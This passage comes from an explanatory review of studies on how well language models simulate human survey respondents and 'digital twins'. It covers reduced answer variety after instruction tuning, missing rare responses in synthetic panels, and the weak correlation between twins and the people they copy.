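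They also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on the most divisive questions. These results are grouped by how much people disagree, not by how rare the situation is. An alarm is rare but the officer's response is predictable, so a good score on questions with wide agreement wouldn't guarantee a good response to alarms.

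Hu and colleagues link the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. Training on text uses the forward direction, while later tuning uses the reverse, which favours a single highly rated answer. If they are right, the loss of minority answers is not one of the three kinds of error expected from log loss.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that later tuning also made predictions of individual choices slightly worse. Their data cover about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. The effect grew in newer generations of the Qwen models. The tuned models' best guesses were right less often than before, which more predictable output alone would not cause. Training on human choices had the opposite effect. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted choices better than the model it came from, even on tasks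 outside its training data.

How one asks for an answer can also remove variety. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, simulated panels of up to 500 people in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026). Each simulated person was described by four facts, such as age and education, and could tick several options on each question. Across all the models, there were 128 options, and no simulated person ticked 66 of them. Two of five models produced no one who had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had.

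No model's panel included anyone who had recently had a child, though 2.5% of real people had. This omission adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average error over the question's 13 options, so an average score hides it.

When Doudkin asked the same simulated people how likely each option was, every option had some support. Some options may have gone unticked because each simulated person gives the most likely answer. If everyone has a 22% chance of having visited an emergency room and gives the more likely answer, nobody reports a visit, even if the 22% is correct. Some options may also have gone unticked by chance, because the 500 people in a panel shared at most 120 different descriptions. This study comes closest to a breakdown by frequency, but it tests rare answers to ordinary questions rather than decisions in rare situations.

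Training on a group's views may preserve more variety than prompting does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares the two methods for ten social groups on 193 questions. Models prompted to answer as a group member gave the same answer every time they were asked in 98 of the 1,930 combinations of group and question, while models trained for each group did so in 25.

Simulations can also exaggerate the differences between groups of people. Four models tested in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) made these gaps two to four times too large. This resembles carrying a common habit over to rare cases by giving a group's usual answer to its unusual members. But the models received only demographic facts, so limited information could also explain the exaggeration. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) also cautions that low variety in a model's answers doesn't by itself show that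 later tuning caused it.

### Digital twins of named people

A digital twin has much more information about the person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

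An accuracy of 0.748 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but it should also be compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers. In an earlier test with the same panel, people matched their own answers only about 82% of the time. The twins' accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of that rate.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This needn't be a fault in a predictor that gives its best guess of a number. If its guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, they should vary only a fifth as much. But an imitator that has to reproduce unusual choices needs to vary its answers as much as people do.

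Limited data explains part of the weak correlation. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program on the same personal information and up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the 500 earlier answers seem to contain little information about the new ones. They also tried newer language models and one trained further on the panel's data, but none did better overall than the original model at its best setting.

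The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the people they were copying didn't. This resembles the error of giving probability to acts the person never performs, but here it probably comes from the language model's general knowledge, since nobody had trained the standard twins on the people's choices.

That knowledge can also make a test too easy. People often keep the option already selected for them, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a new one. A test built from well-known accidents could mislead in the same way, because the model's training data may already include what people did.
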